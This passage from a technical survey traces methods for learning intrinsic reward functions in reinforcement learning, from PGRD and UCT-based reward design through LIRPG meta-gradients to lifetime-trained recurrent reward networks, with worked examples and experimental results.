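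where b∗ is the action that looks best at o′. This adds up the effects of η on all the rewards that the agent expects along its planned path, so the agent can calculate the gradient while it plans. According to Sorg, the cost of each step stays proportional to the cost of the agent's own planning.

The agent then chooses an action from a softmax over these values. With μ(a) for the probability of the chosen action and x for the extrinsic reward that follows, PGRD makes two updates at every step:

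z ← βz + ∇ log μ(a)

η ← η + α (x z − λη)

The vector z is a fading record of which changes to η would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. When extrinsic reward arrives, η moves in the direction of z, which makes the planner more likely to choose those actions again. The term with λ keeps the reward parameters from growing without limit. Dabney and Barto changed the reward between lifetimes, but PGRD changes it during an agent's lifetime, and Sorg and colleagues believed it was the first algorithm to do so.

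Sorg and colleagues proved that η converges to a stable point of an approximate gradient, typically near a local optimum of the extrinsic return. The proof assumes that the model stays fixed, that the agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts, that λ is positive and that the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. It also assumes that η never reaches a value where the policy has no derivative. The experiments did not meet these conditions. They kept α constant, set λ to zero and capped the rewards between −1 and 1 instead, and in most of the foraging tests the agent was still learning its model. The measured improvements are therefore evidence for the method separate from the proof.

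A second theorem concerns agents whose model of the world is wrong. If the reward function has a separate entry for each pair of observation and action, then for any model, however bad, some setting of those entries produces any softmax policy the designer might want. Let C(o, a) be the action values behind the desired policy. The reward

r(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max_b C(o′, b)

makes a planner with unlimited depth arrive at exactly C, because it subtracts whatever the faulty model adds. In this case the reward function has to contain the whole policy, and planning contributes nothing. At depth 0, where the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, the two are simply the same, and PGRD turns into an existing policy gradient method called OLPOMDP.

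### What PGRD gained in foraging and Acrobot

The main tests used the foraging grid with three corridors, but the agent could now see the worm, and each move had a 10% chance of failing. The worm was never more than six steps away, so an agent that planned six steps ahead had nothing to gain from a different reward. At every smaller planning depth, agents that adapted their reward clearly outperformed agents that kept the extrinsic one. With a separate reward entry for each observation and action, all the agents that adapted their reward approached the best possible return within 5,000 steps.

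A smaller set of features, based on how recently the agent had visited each place and taken each action there, helped only agents that planned far enough ahead. Those that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best return sooner than with the full table, but those that planned fewer than three steps ahead never reached it.

With a fixed model in which the corridors had no walls, PGRD still reached the best return at every planning depth, as the theorem suggests, but learning took more than ten times as long. The agent that ignored the model learned fastest. In a third test, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it. Agents that planned with the extrinsic reward then did worse than agents that did not plan, while PGRD improved agents at every depth. On Acrobot, an agent that planned six steps ahead and adapted its reward did better than one that adapted its reward without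 planning.

These experiments used very small worlds, and Sorg and colleagues picked the best α and β for each planning depth. They did not compare PGRD with exhaustive or evolutionary search. But in the easier foraging tests, the agents improved their reward functions over 5,000 steps, half of a single lifetime in Boxes, with no separate search beforehand except the tuning of α and β.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, then extended PGRD to UCT, a widely used planner that can handle larger problems. UCT simulates many possible futures from the current state and spends more of its simulations on the promising ones. Designers often help such planners with a *leaf-evaluation heuristic*, a number added at the end of each simulated future to estimate the value of everything beyond it. Sorg and colleagues showed that for many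 agents any such heuristic has an equivalent reward function, but some reward functions have no equivalent heuristic, because a reward can influence every step of a simulated future and not only its end.

### Paying for the search out of the agent's own time

An agent that learns its reward while it acts has less time for planning. Bratman and colleagues asked whether learning the reward is worth the lost planning time, which they called the question of strong mitigation. They limited the processor time for each decision and compared planners that used all of it to plan for the extrinsic reward with agents that used part of it to improve their own reward.

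In a small foraging world, agents that learned a reward did better than an ordinary planner when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner could look far enough ahead to do better, and at a depth of 11 steps it acted optimally. In a larger foraging world, where the agents used UCT and a correct model, the ordinary planner needed about 8 milliseconds per decision to overtake the agents that learned a reward. When the agents had to learn their models in that world, learning a reward gave better results at every time limit tested, partly because the rewards encouraged exploration, which improved the models.

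The outer loop in these experiments did not have to use a gradient. Bratman and colleagues tested PGRD alongside AtEase, an algorithm that tries rewards from a fixed list and keeps each one for a while before judging it. In the small foraging world, the list had 125 entries, covering five possible values for each of three weights, and agents using AtEase also beat the ordinary planner when time was short. In another task, a taxi had to collect and deliver passengers. An outer loop that used Q-learning to pick one of 36 reward functions according to the situation did best when the time limit was below about 4 milliseconds, in effect by setting subgoals for the planner. AtEase did poorly in this task because no single reward on the list was much use throughout a trip. The Q-learning outer loop also did poorly once the planner had to learn its own model.

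The largest test used the board game Othello, on 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 boards. PGRD adjusted 64 numbers, one for each square of the full board, over 30,000 games against a fixed UCT opponent. Reward learning nearly doubled the time per decision when simulations were longest and most numerous. But given the same time per decision, agents with learned rewards played better than ordinary planners, even though they ran fewer or shorter simulations. Part of this advantage may come from memory, because the learned reward retained information from earlier games, while the ordinary UCT player started afresh at every move.

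### Reward bonuses for Atari games

All these reward functions depended on hand-designed features. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) replaced those features with a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. The network took the last four screens of an Atari video game as input and produced a bonus for each possible action. UCT then planned with the sum of this bonus and the change in the game's score, using the game emulator as a perfect model.

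The original PGRD did not work with this network because its gradient estimates varied so much that the network's parameters could diverge. Guo and colleagues stabilised it by subtracting the average recent reward from each new one, so that a reward strengthened the actions before it only when it was above that average. They trained a separate bonus for each of 25 games, for up to 5,000 plays or a million steps, then froze it and measured the average score over 20 further plays.

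The bonus improved UCT significantly in 18 of the 25 games, and in four of them the score rose more than tenfold. It also slowed each decision from about 200 milliseconds to about 300. Guo and colleagues therefore gave ordinary UCT about as much time, letting it simulate either twice as far ahead or twice as many futures. The learned bonus still beat the better of these two versions in 15 of the 18 games. The table shows some of the largest gains and some of the games in which extra planning helped more than the bonus.

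| Game | UCT with game score | UCT with learned bonus | UCT with more planning (better of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Q*bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 144,410 |

The comparison includes the time it takes to use a bonus but not the time it takes to learn one. At 300 milliseconds each, a million decisions take about three and a half days, and each game needed its own training. By the standard of Bratman and colleagues, learning a bonus is worthwhile only for someone who then plays the same game for long enough. Guo and colleagues chose the learning rate based on its results on Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert, two of the games in which the bonus did well.

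The bonuses they examined steered the planner away from dangers too far ahead for it to find reliably. In Q*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and can fall off the edge, but it falls for many steps before the player loses a life, and the score does not change during the fall. The network gave a negative bonus to the move that led over the edge and positive bonuses to the others. In Ms. Pac-Man, it rewarded turning away from an approaching enemy. The network had learned to recognise these situations from the pixels alone.

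UCT suits this approach because it recomputes its actions from the reward at every decision, so changing the reward immediately changes the agent's behaviour. Most agents that learn to play from pixels have no emulator to plan with, and they store what they have learned in the weights of a policy network. The reward affects their behaviour only through updates to those weights, so a gradient for the reward has to pass through the updates, as it did in Dabney and Barto's tables.

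## Differentiating through a policy update, 2018

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, passed the gradient through a single update of a policy network instead of a whole lifetime of updates. Their algorithm, LIRPG, changes the reward function every time the agent updates its policy, so the reward function and the policy both improve while the agent learns one task. PGRD also changed the reward during the agent's lifetime, but only for agents that plan with a model.

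Zheng and colleagues wrote that learning rewards for agents that are themselves learning was still an open problem. Singh and colleagues had found rewards for learning agents in 2009, but by exhaustive search. LIRPG used a gradient instead, and it worked with neural networks that take raw game screens as input.

### The chain rule for one update

The agent has a policy with parameters θ and a reward function with parameters η, which gives an intrinsic reward r_η(s, a) for each state and action. The policy learns from the extrinsic reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward, where λ is a small weight. The reward function learns from the extrinsic reward alone. J_ex(θ) is the expected extrinsic return of a policy with parameters θ.

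In each round, the agent first acts with its current policy and then makes an ordinary policy gradient update:

θ′ = θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here α is the inner step size and Gₜ is the return from step t, counting both rewards. LIRPG then works out how the extrinsic return under the new parameters θ′ would have changed if the intrinsic rewards had been slightly different. The rewards affect that return only through θ′, so the chain rule splits the answer into two factors:

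dJ_ex/dη = (dJ_ex/dθ′) · (dθ′/dη)

The left-hand factor is a policy gradient for the extrinsic reward, taken at θ′. The right-hand factor is the derivative of the update itself. The old parameters θ and the extrinsic rewards in Gₜ do not depend on η, so they drop out and leave

dθ′/dη = αλ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where the last gradient is with respect to η. Finally, LIRPG moves η a small step in the direction of dJ_ex/dη, and the next round starts from θ′.

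A higher intrinsic reward at some step makes the actions leading up to it more likely. If that also raises the extrinsic return, the product of the two factors is positive and LIRPG raises the intrinsic reward. Otherwise LIRPG lowers it. The agent could follow the extrinsic gradient without an intrinsic reward, and its own update already includes the extrinsic reward. But the reward network retains what it learned from many earlier updates, and it gives a reward at every step, even when the task gives none.

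### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent chooses once between actions a1 and a2. Its policy has one parameter, θ, with π(a1) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, so both actions start with probability 0.5. The extrinsic reward is 1 for a1 and 0 for a2. The agent learns only from its intrinsic rewards r1 and r2, which both start at 0, and the inner step size is 1.

The intrinsic return that the agent can expect is π(a1)r1 + π(a2)r2. Its derivative with respect to θ is π(a1)π(a2)(r1 − r2), which is 0.25(r1 − r2) at the start. The inner update therefore gives

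θ′ = 0 + 1 × 0.25(r1 − r2)

When both rewards are 0, θ′ is also 0 and the agent learns nothing, but the derivatives of the update are still dθ′/dr1 = 0.25 and dθ′/dr2 = −0.25. The expected extrinsic return is π(a1), and its derivative at θ′ = 0 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying these derivatives gives a meta-gradient of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for r1 and −0.0625 for r2.

An outer step of size 4 sets r1 to +0.25 and r2 to −0.25. If the agent now repeats its update from θ = 0, it reaches θ′ = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the probability of a1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.531.

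Further outer steps would keep widening the gap between the two rewards, because a wider gap always helps here. LIRPG keeps each intrinsic reward between −1 and 1. At those limits, one update from θ = 0 raises π(a1) to about 0.622, compared with 0.562 if the agent learned from the extrinsic reward. That advantage comes entirely from the wider gap, and a larger inner step size would have had the same effect. A learned reward can therefore outperform the extrinsic one without containing any knowledge about the task.

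A search that uses only scores has to try different rewards, let an agent learn from each version and compare the extrinsic returns. If it raises r1 to 0.1, the update gives θ′ = 0.025 and π(a1) ≈ 0.50625. Dividing the gain of 0.00625 by 0.1 recovers the slope of 0.0625, and a separate test of r2 gives the other slope. But a real search has to estimate the expected return from individual trials that return 0 or 1. It would need about 51,000 trials of each version to detect a difference of 0.00625 at two standard errors. Larger changes are easier to detect, and about 130 trials each are enough to tell rewards of +1 and −1 from rewards of 0.

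The meta-gradient needs much less experience because the algorithm can calculate how the rewards change θ′ and how θ′ changes the action probabilities. In this noise-free problem, an estimate from a single action is either zero or has the right sign. The difference grows with the number of reward parameters, since a search that tests them one at a time needs an extra learner for each. The layer sizes that Zheng and colleagues give imply that their reward network for Atari games had about 1.7 million parameters.

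### Using the same experience twice

The left-hand factor describes the new policy, so estimating it properly would take fresh experience collected with θ′. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by reusing the experience from the start of the round. They corrected for the change of policy by *importance sampling*, which weights each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimate for one action becomes

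G_ex · ∇π(a | s; θ′) / π(a | s; θ)

where G_ex is the extrinsic return that followed the action. LIRPG therefore needs no more experience than the agent would have collected anyway.

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, who developed a similar method at the same time, warned in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this reuse may cause problems in environments with a lot of randomness, because the errors in the two factors become correlated. In the two-action problem, for example, if the agent samples one action and uses it for both factors, the meta-gradient averages 0.125 for r1 and 0 for r2, instead of 0.0625 and −0.0625. The gap between the rewards still grows at the right rate, but r1 rises twice as fast as it should and r2 does not fall.

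Larger batches reduce this error, and in the two-action problem it disappears if the algorithm first subtracts the average extrinsic return. LIRPG used both remedies in some form. Each of its Atari updates used 80 steps, five from each of 16 copies of the game, and a separate value network estimated the extrinsic return. Xu and colleagues instead used one batch for the agent's update and another to evaluate the result, then swapped the two, so their method also needed no extra experience. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same chain rule with separate batches to train a coefficient in the agent's update.

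### Fifteen Atari games

For Atari, Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C (advantage actor-critic), a widely used policy gradient method that subtracts a learned value estimate from each return. They used OpenAI's public implementation with its default settings. They chose 15 games in which A2C was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement, and ran each agent five times per game for 50 million steps.

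They compared LIRPG with A2C alone and with two versions of A2C with hand-designed bonuses. One version received 0.01 at every step, which rewards the agent for staying alive. The other received a bonus, calculated by a method called pixel-SimHash, for reaching screens it had rarely seen. The table shows LIRPG's gains, normalised by human scores, in eight of the games.

| Game | Gain over A2C | Gain over A2C with survival bonus | Gain over A2C with novelty bonus |
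|---|---|---|---|
| Up'n Down | 189% | 179% | 62% |
| Asterix | 44% | −7% | 5% |
| Tennis | 31% | 6% | 32% |
| Beam Rider | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| Q*bert | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Demon Attack | 9% | 38% | 7% |
| Space Invaders | 5% | −11% | 11% |
| Atlantis | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Median of all 15 | 14% | 6% | 7% |

LIRPG beat plain A2C in all 15 games. Much of the average gain came from Up'n Down, one of the games in which the bonus learned by Guo and colleagues had lowered a planner's score. In Asterix and Space Invaders, A2C did better with an unlearned, constant bonus for staying alive than with LIRPG.

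The tuning also favoured LIRPG. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four values of another weight, and reported the best result. They chose the survival bonus from four values on just two games, and took the novelty bonus's settings from earlier work. A gain of 2 or 3 per cent over five runs could easily come from picking the best of up to 24 combinations. The gains in Up'n Down and Tennis are probably too large to explain this way.

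To examine the learned rewards, they froze the reward function and policy from one good run of each game and recorded another 100,000 steps. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied considerably over time, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The policy chose actions with higher average rewards more often, as one would expect from training on those rewards. Guo and colleagues had identified the situations that their learned rewards favored in Q*bert and Ms. Pac-Man, but this analysis doesn't do so.

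### Simulated robots with delayed rewards

The second set of experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent controls the joints of simple robots. The learner was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. To make learning harder, Zheng and colleagues withheld the extrinsic reward and gave the agent the accumulated total every 10, 20 or 40 steps. Each agent trained for a million steps, with ten runs per robot. This time they used the same LIRPG settings for all five robots, but chose the best survival bonus separately for each.

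With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG clearly improved on PPO for four of the five robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid) but did worse than PPO on Ant. A survival bonus helped Hopper and Walker2d, but LIRPG outperformed it on every robot except HalfCheetah, where the two were about equal.

They also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone, as in the two-action example, so the extrinsic reward affected the policy only through the reward network. Three robots learned about as well as with both rewards, Hopper did worse and HalfCheetah did better. This is good evidence that the network had learned much of the task. The robots could not have learned to walk from a survival bonus alone, because it does not reward moving forward.

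The benefit seems to depend on the delay. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, ran the published LIRPG code on MuJoCo tasks with their usual per-step rewards. LIRPG did not improve PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. They suggested that it may work best when rewards are sparse, but objected that delayed rewards are a poor imitation of sparse ones, because the agent still receives reward at regular intervals whether or not it has achieved anything.

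Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own method, which fed part of the reward network's parameters into the policy network. A change in η then alters the agent's behaviour directly, so the gradient needs no derivative of an update. Their agents often learned more slowly at first but ended with higher returns than both PPO and LIRPG. On Hopper, this direct gradient worked better alone than combined with LIRPG's gradient. A reward can therefore be trained by gradient without differentiating through an update, and on these tasks that worked better.

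### Tuning the return instead of the reward

Xu and colleagues applied the same chain rule to the way an agent adds up rewards, leaving the rewards themselves unchanged. Their η consisted of the discount factor and a number that controls *bootstrapping*, the use of value estimates in place of rewards the agent has not yet seen. They tested the method on 57 Atari games with IMPALA, a large-scale actor-critic system, for 200 million frames per game. When games started from positions in human play, tuning the discount factor by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the median score from 144 to 212 per cent of the human level, and learning both numbers raised it to 293 per cent. From the usual opening positions, learning both gave a smaller gain over the hand-tuned agent, from 257 to 288 per cent, and learning the bootstrapping number alone slightly lowered the score. The agent also had to receive the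 current discount factor as an input. Without it, the median fell to 183 per cent, below the hand-tuned agent, because the value function could not adapt quickly enough to the changing return. The meta-gradient slowed training from about 20,000 to about 13,000 steps per second.

LIRPG's agents had no such input, even though their rewards changed too. But a reward network can treat every state differently, while Xu and colleagues learned just two numbers for each game. In early tests, they found no significant benefit from learning different values for different states.

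In *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum*, Wang, Ye and Liu (2019) replaced the discount factor with a network that weights each reward in the return based on a whole stretch of experience. They compared it with A2C and LIRPG on 12 Atari games. It helped most in games such as Bowling and Frostbite, where the first reward can take a long time to come. In games with frequent rewards, it raised some scores and lowered others. Like the MuJoCo results, this suggests that meta-gradients are most useful when the ordinary return gives the agent little to learn from.

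### What a single update leaves out

LIRPG learns a reward function for one agent on one task during one lifetime. The reward changes along with the policy, so it suits the agent's current policy. Training does not test whether a new agent could learn from the final version. In the optimal reward problem, by contrast, a fixed reward function has to work for new agents from the start of their lives.

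LIRPG also treats the parameters θ at the start of a round as constant, although they already depend on η through earlier versions of the reward. A full derivative would include those earlier effects. Xu and colleagues described a decaying record that could carry some of them forward, much like the vector z in PGRD, but turned it off in their Atari experiments.

The meta-gradient also ignores a reward's effect on later updates, which matters more. J_ex(θ′) is the return of an episode played with the policy right after the update, so it doesn't include the benefit of exploration that raises returns only a hundred updates later. In the step condition of Boxes, every extrinsic return in the first half of the agent's life is zero, so the left-hand factor is zero and LIRPG would get no signal to reward opening a box. The exhaustive search found a reward for opening boxes because it scored each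 candidate over a complete lifetime.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives the gradient through one update for a simple tabular learner. To a close approximation, a reward function scores well if it favours the same actions in each state as the extrinsic reward. That paper uses an expert policy to judge which actions are better, whereas LIRPG has to estimate this from the agent's own recent experience. LIRPG can therefore strengthen behaviour that has already earned extrinsic reward, but it cannot guide the agent towards a goal the agent has never reached.

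LIRPG's reward also depends only on the current state and action, so unlike the foraging agent's exploration bonus, it cannot favour actions that the agent has neglected. Researchers can add a separate bonus for this purpose. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave groups of PPO agents LIRPG's reward, a hand-designed, task-independent bonus, or both.

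In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) identified the same limits in LIRPG, which could not learn to explore across episodes and whose rewards did not transfer to other agents. They still used the chain rule, but gave the reward function a memory of the agent's whole history and trained it over many lifetimes to increase the lifetime return.

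## Training a reward function on the return of a whole lifetime, 2019 to 2020

Zheng and colleagues released their method for training rewards over many lifetimes in 2019 and published it in 2020. It applies a meta-gradient to the optimal reward problem, which Singh and colleagues had approached by exhaustive search.

### One reward function for many agents

At the start of each lifetime, the method draws a task M from a distribution P and random policy parameters θ₀ from a distribution Θ. The agent then learns from the reward function with parameters η until its lifetime ends after T steps. The aim is to find the η that maximises

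J(η) = 𝔼[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T ], with M ~ P and θ₀ ~ Θ

where rₜ is the extrinsic reward at step t. The sum is the lifetime return, and it carries on past the end of each episode. In the terms of Singh and colleagues, the lifetime return is the fitness and the agent is a policy gradient learner with random starting weights.

When a lifetime ends, the method discards the policy and keeps η. A reward function can therefore score well only if new agents learn well from it. LIRPG's reward could help by correcting the behavior of one partly trained policy, but such corrections don't improve the score here. The reward function also can't just encode the route to one goal, because the next agent may face a different task.

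Zheng and colleagues note that other objectives are possible, such as the return of the final episode alone. That objective would not count the reward an agent loses while it is learning. The lifetime return does, so exploration raises J(η) only if the agent later gains more reward from it than it gave up while exploring.

### The algorithm

Training goes through these steps:

1. Draw a task and random parameters for a new policy.
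2. Let the agent act for a few steps, then update its policy with a policy gradient on the intrinsic reward. Do this N times.
3. Update η with a meta-gradient calculated through those N policy updates.
4. Update the lifetime value function, which estimates the extrinsic reward still to come in the lifetime.
5. Return to step 2 with the latest policy or, if the lifetime is over, to step 1.

The policy update in step 2 has the same form as LIRPG's, but its return includes only intrinsic rewards, so the agent can learn about its task only through them. These rewards are summed from each step to the end of the episode, with a discount factor of 0.9.

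Zheng and colleagues set N to 5 and ran 64 lifetimes in parallel, each with its own task and agent. They updated η 200,000 times, each time using the average of the 64 meta-gradients, which was less noisy than a single one.

Their tasks were small grid worlds. In Random ABC, the agent's policy is updated every four steps and η every five policy updates, so η changes up to 25 times in a lifetime of at most 500 steps. In the task with the longest lifetimes, which last 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each, η can change 6,250 times during one agent's life. J(η) is defined for a reward function that stays the same for a whole lifetime, so training only approximates it. Zheng and colleagues evaluated the finished reward function by training new agents on it. The lifetime value function also carries over between lifetimes during training, but it is used only to improve η, so the new agents do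 not need it.

### A reward function with a memory

The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. It uses long short-term memory, the design that Dabney and Barto had hoped would help with vanishing gradients, but here its purpose is to remember the agent's past. At step t the network's input is the history of the lifetime so far,

hₜ = (s₀, a₀, r₁, d₁, s₁, …, rₜ, dₜ, sₜ)

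where dₜ marks whether an episode has just ended. Its output is the intrinsic reward for arriving in state sₜ. An arctangent function keeps this number between about −1.57 and 1.57.

The history matters because the value of visiting a place can depend on what has already happened. Suppose an invisible goal stays on one square of a grid for the agent's whole life. Until the agent finds the goal, only the squares it hasn't visited are worth checking, and afterward it has no reason to check any other square. The foraging agent's exploration bonus used a hand-built counter to distinguish neglected actions from recent ones, whereas a recurrent network can learn what to keep track of.

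The history includes the extrinsic rewards, which is how information about the current task reaches the agent. The policy takes only the current state as input, and only its weights carry over from one episode to the next. If an object turns out to be valuable in the first episode, the reward network can keep rewarding the agent for going to that object until the policy has learned to do so.

LIRPG's reward also changed during a lifetime, but only because the algorithm kept changing η. A reward function with memory can change the reward as the history grows, even when η is fixed. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes learned rewards that depend on the state and action, shaping rewards based on a potential, and rewards that depend on the history. The last kind is the most general, since it can express the other two.

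### The meta-gradient of a lifetime

To derive the meta-gradient, Zheng and colleagues treat the agent and its learning process as one large policy with parameters η. Given η and the starting parameters θ₀, the history up to step t fixes every policy update so far. It therefore also fixes the current parameters θₜ and the probability of each action. This means that an ordinary policy gradient applies to η, and the chain rule then gives

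∇J(η) = 𝔼[ Σₜ Lₜ · ∇_θ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θₜ) · ∇_η θₜ ]

Lₜ is the total extrinsic reward from step t to the end of the lifetime. The derivation leaves out discounting. The middle factor is the change in θₜ that would make the chosen action more likely, and ∇_η θₜ describes how η has affected θₜ through the earlier updates. When an action leads to a high return over the rest of the lifetime, the gradient moves η in the direction that would have made that action more likely.

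The method can be seen as a special case of RL², an earlier method that trains a recurrent network to act over a whole lifetime. A network trained by RL² can use its experience in any way that helps, whereas in this method experience can change behaviour only through policy gradient updates on the intrinsic reward.

The formula also avoids a difficulty in LIRPG, which reused experience from before an update to evaluate the updated policy and had to correct for the mismatch. The new formula evaluates the updated policy on the agent's next steps in the same lifetime, which that policy chooses.

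Lₜ also credits an action for what later policies learn from it. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) divided the exact meta-gradient into two parts. One credits a policy with the return it collects itself. The other, which they call the sampling correction, credits it with the return of later policies that learned from its experience. They pointed out that most meta-gradient algorithms, including LIRPG, omit the sampling correction, and they knew of no algorithm with truncation that included it. But rearranging their formula shows that the sampling correction is the part of Lₜ that later policies collect, so the lifetime return includes it.

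### A costly first episode

Random ABC shows why this matters. The agent is in a room with three objects, A, B and C, and an episode ends when it reaches one of them or after ten steps. At the start of each lifetime, the task draws a value uniformly for each object, between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. These values stay the same for 50 episodes, but a new agent does not know them.

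A trip to A earns 0 on average and a trip to C earns 0.25, so C is the better choice for a single episode. An agent that always goes to C earns 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 over its lifetime, on average. Zheng and colleagues compared their agents with a hand-written strategy that tries A in the first episode and C in the second, then goes to the better of the two for the remaining 48. The better of the two is worth about 0.396 on average, because the agent can avoid A once it knows that A is bad. The average lifetime return of this strategy is therefore

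0 + 0.25 + 48 × 0.3958 ≈ 19.25

On average it is still behind after three episodes and ahead after four. (A slightly better strategy would skip C whenever A turns out to be worth more than 0.5.)

A is worth more than C in only 37.5 per cent of lifetimes, so most trips to A don't increase the agent's return. But an unsuccessful trip reduces it only slightly. If C is worth 0.2 and A is worth −0.6, the agent that tries A ends up with 9.2 instead of 10. If A is worth 0.8, it ends up with 39.4.

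A meta-gradient based on the return of single episodes would compare 0 with 0.25 and discourage the first trip to A. One based on the lifetime return compares 19.25 with 12.5 and encourages it. However, it encourages exploration only to the extent that the reward function already helps agents use what they find. Early in training, the reward function may not yet lead agents that find a valuable A back to it, and then trying A has no later benefit.

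### Estimating the rest of the lifetime

The method updates η long before a lifetime is over, when most of Lₜ is still unknown. It therefore adds up the extrinsic rewards of the next n steps and uses an estimate for everything after them:

Lₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(hₜ₊ₙ; φ)

V is the lifetime value function, a second recurrent network with parameters φ and the same inputs as the reward network. It learns by temporal-difference learning, which moves an earlier estimate towards a later one that includes more of the actual reward:

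φ ← φ + α′ [ Lₜ − V(hₜ; φ) ] ∇V(hₜ; φ)

Suppose that the n steps in Random ABC end with the agent's first visit to A, that agents follow the hand-written strategy from then on and that there is no discounting. If A gave −0.6, agents would then make 49 trips to C, so an accurate V would be 49 × 0.25 = 12.25, for a total of 11.65. If A gave 0.8, they would make one trip to C and 48 to A, so V would be 0.25 + 48 × 0.8 = 38.65, for a total of 39.45. An estimate based on the current state alone could not distinguish these cases, because the next episode can start in the same state after either.

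V also differs from an ordinary value function in that it estimates the agent's return as its policy keeps changing, rather than the return of its current policy. The network does not receive the policy's weights, but the history contains the number of episodes so far and the agent's behaviour in them, which are both clues to how much the agent still has to learn.

The agent's own value function would be a poor substitute because it predicts intrinsic reward within a single episode. A mismatch in the discount factor alone can do harm. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, studied agents that tune their own discount factor by meta-gradient. Existing methods used the same value function in the inner and outer loops, although the outer loop usually has a higher discount factor. This could bias the meta-gradient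 towards short-sighted policies, and on a toy problem it made learning fail completely. Adding a second value function with the outer discount factor fixed this.

Zheng and colleagues used an outer discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. This discounting is mild enough for Random ABC. If each episode takes four steps, it reduces the averages of 19.25 and 12.5 to about 7.9 and 5.3, and exploring is still clearly better. But in a much longer lifetime, the "lifetime return" is mostly the return of the next few hundred steps. In the step condition of Boxes, where food first appears after 10,000 steps, this discount factor would leave almost no credit for handling boxes until shortly before then.

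*MAGE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents over several episodes, also credits actions with the results of later episodes. It uses one discount factor for steps within an episode and another between episodes, so the credit does not shrink when the episodes in between are longer.

### What truncation still leaves out

The other difficulty is ∇_η θₜ, the effect of the reward parameters on the current policy. The policy results from every update since the start of the lifetime, and η has influenced all of them. Vuorio and colleagues write the full derivative as a sum over these updates. Each update contributes a direct effect of η and an indirect effect, because η had already changed the parameters the update started from.

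A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, and passing a gradient back through all of them takes too much memory. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the policy at the start of each group of five updates as a constant and count only the effects of η within that group. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, most methods that train over long lifetimes use this kind of truncation, although it biases the result.

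The lifetime value function does not remove this bias. It improves the estimate of Lₜ, which measures how good an action was, but adds none of the missing terms to ∇_η θₜ. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, and a small increase in η raises that parameter at a rate of 0.01 in each of the first 95 updates and lowers it at the same rate in each of the next five. Leaving out indirect effects, the full derivative after 100 updates is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The truncated derivative, which covers only the last five updates, is −0.05, so even a perfect estimate of Lₜ would move η in the wrong direction.

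Some long-term effects still count despite truncation. In Random ABC, five policy updates cover 20 steps, enough for at least two episodes. An intrinsic reward can change the agent's choice of object within that time, and V can then account for what that choice brings over many later episodes. But however accurate V is, the reward gets no credit for effects that build up slowly in the policy's weights and change the agent's behaviour only after the five updates.

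*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) offers a way to look further ahead. The learner first continues for some extra updates, and the parameters it reaches become a target. The outer loop then adjusts the meta-parameters so that the learner gets closer to this target within the original number of updates. The method treats the target as a constant, so it doesn't need to pass the gradient through the extra updates.

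## What lifetime-trained rewards encoded, compared with evolved rewards

Zheng and colleagues tested their method in four small grid worlds. In each world, some facts stay the same across lifetimes, so a reward function can store them, while each new agent has to learn the rest.

| World | Episodes per lifetime | Step limit per episode | Same in every lifetime | Left for the agent to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
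| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 | One hidden goal, which stays put for life | Where the goal is |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 | B is never worth more than C | What A and C are worth |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 | Boxes open only with the key | What boxes A and C are worth |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 | A and C trade values every 250 episodes | Which object pays at the moment |

For each world, they trained a reward function, used it to train new agents, and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. They do not say whether the seeds include separate training runs of the reward function itself.

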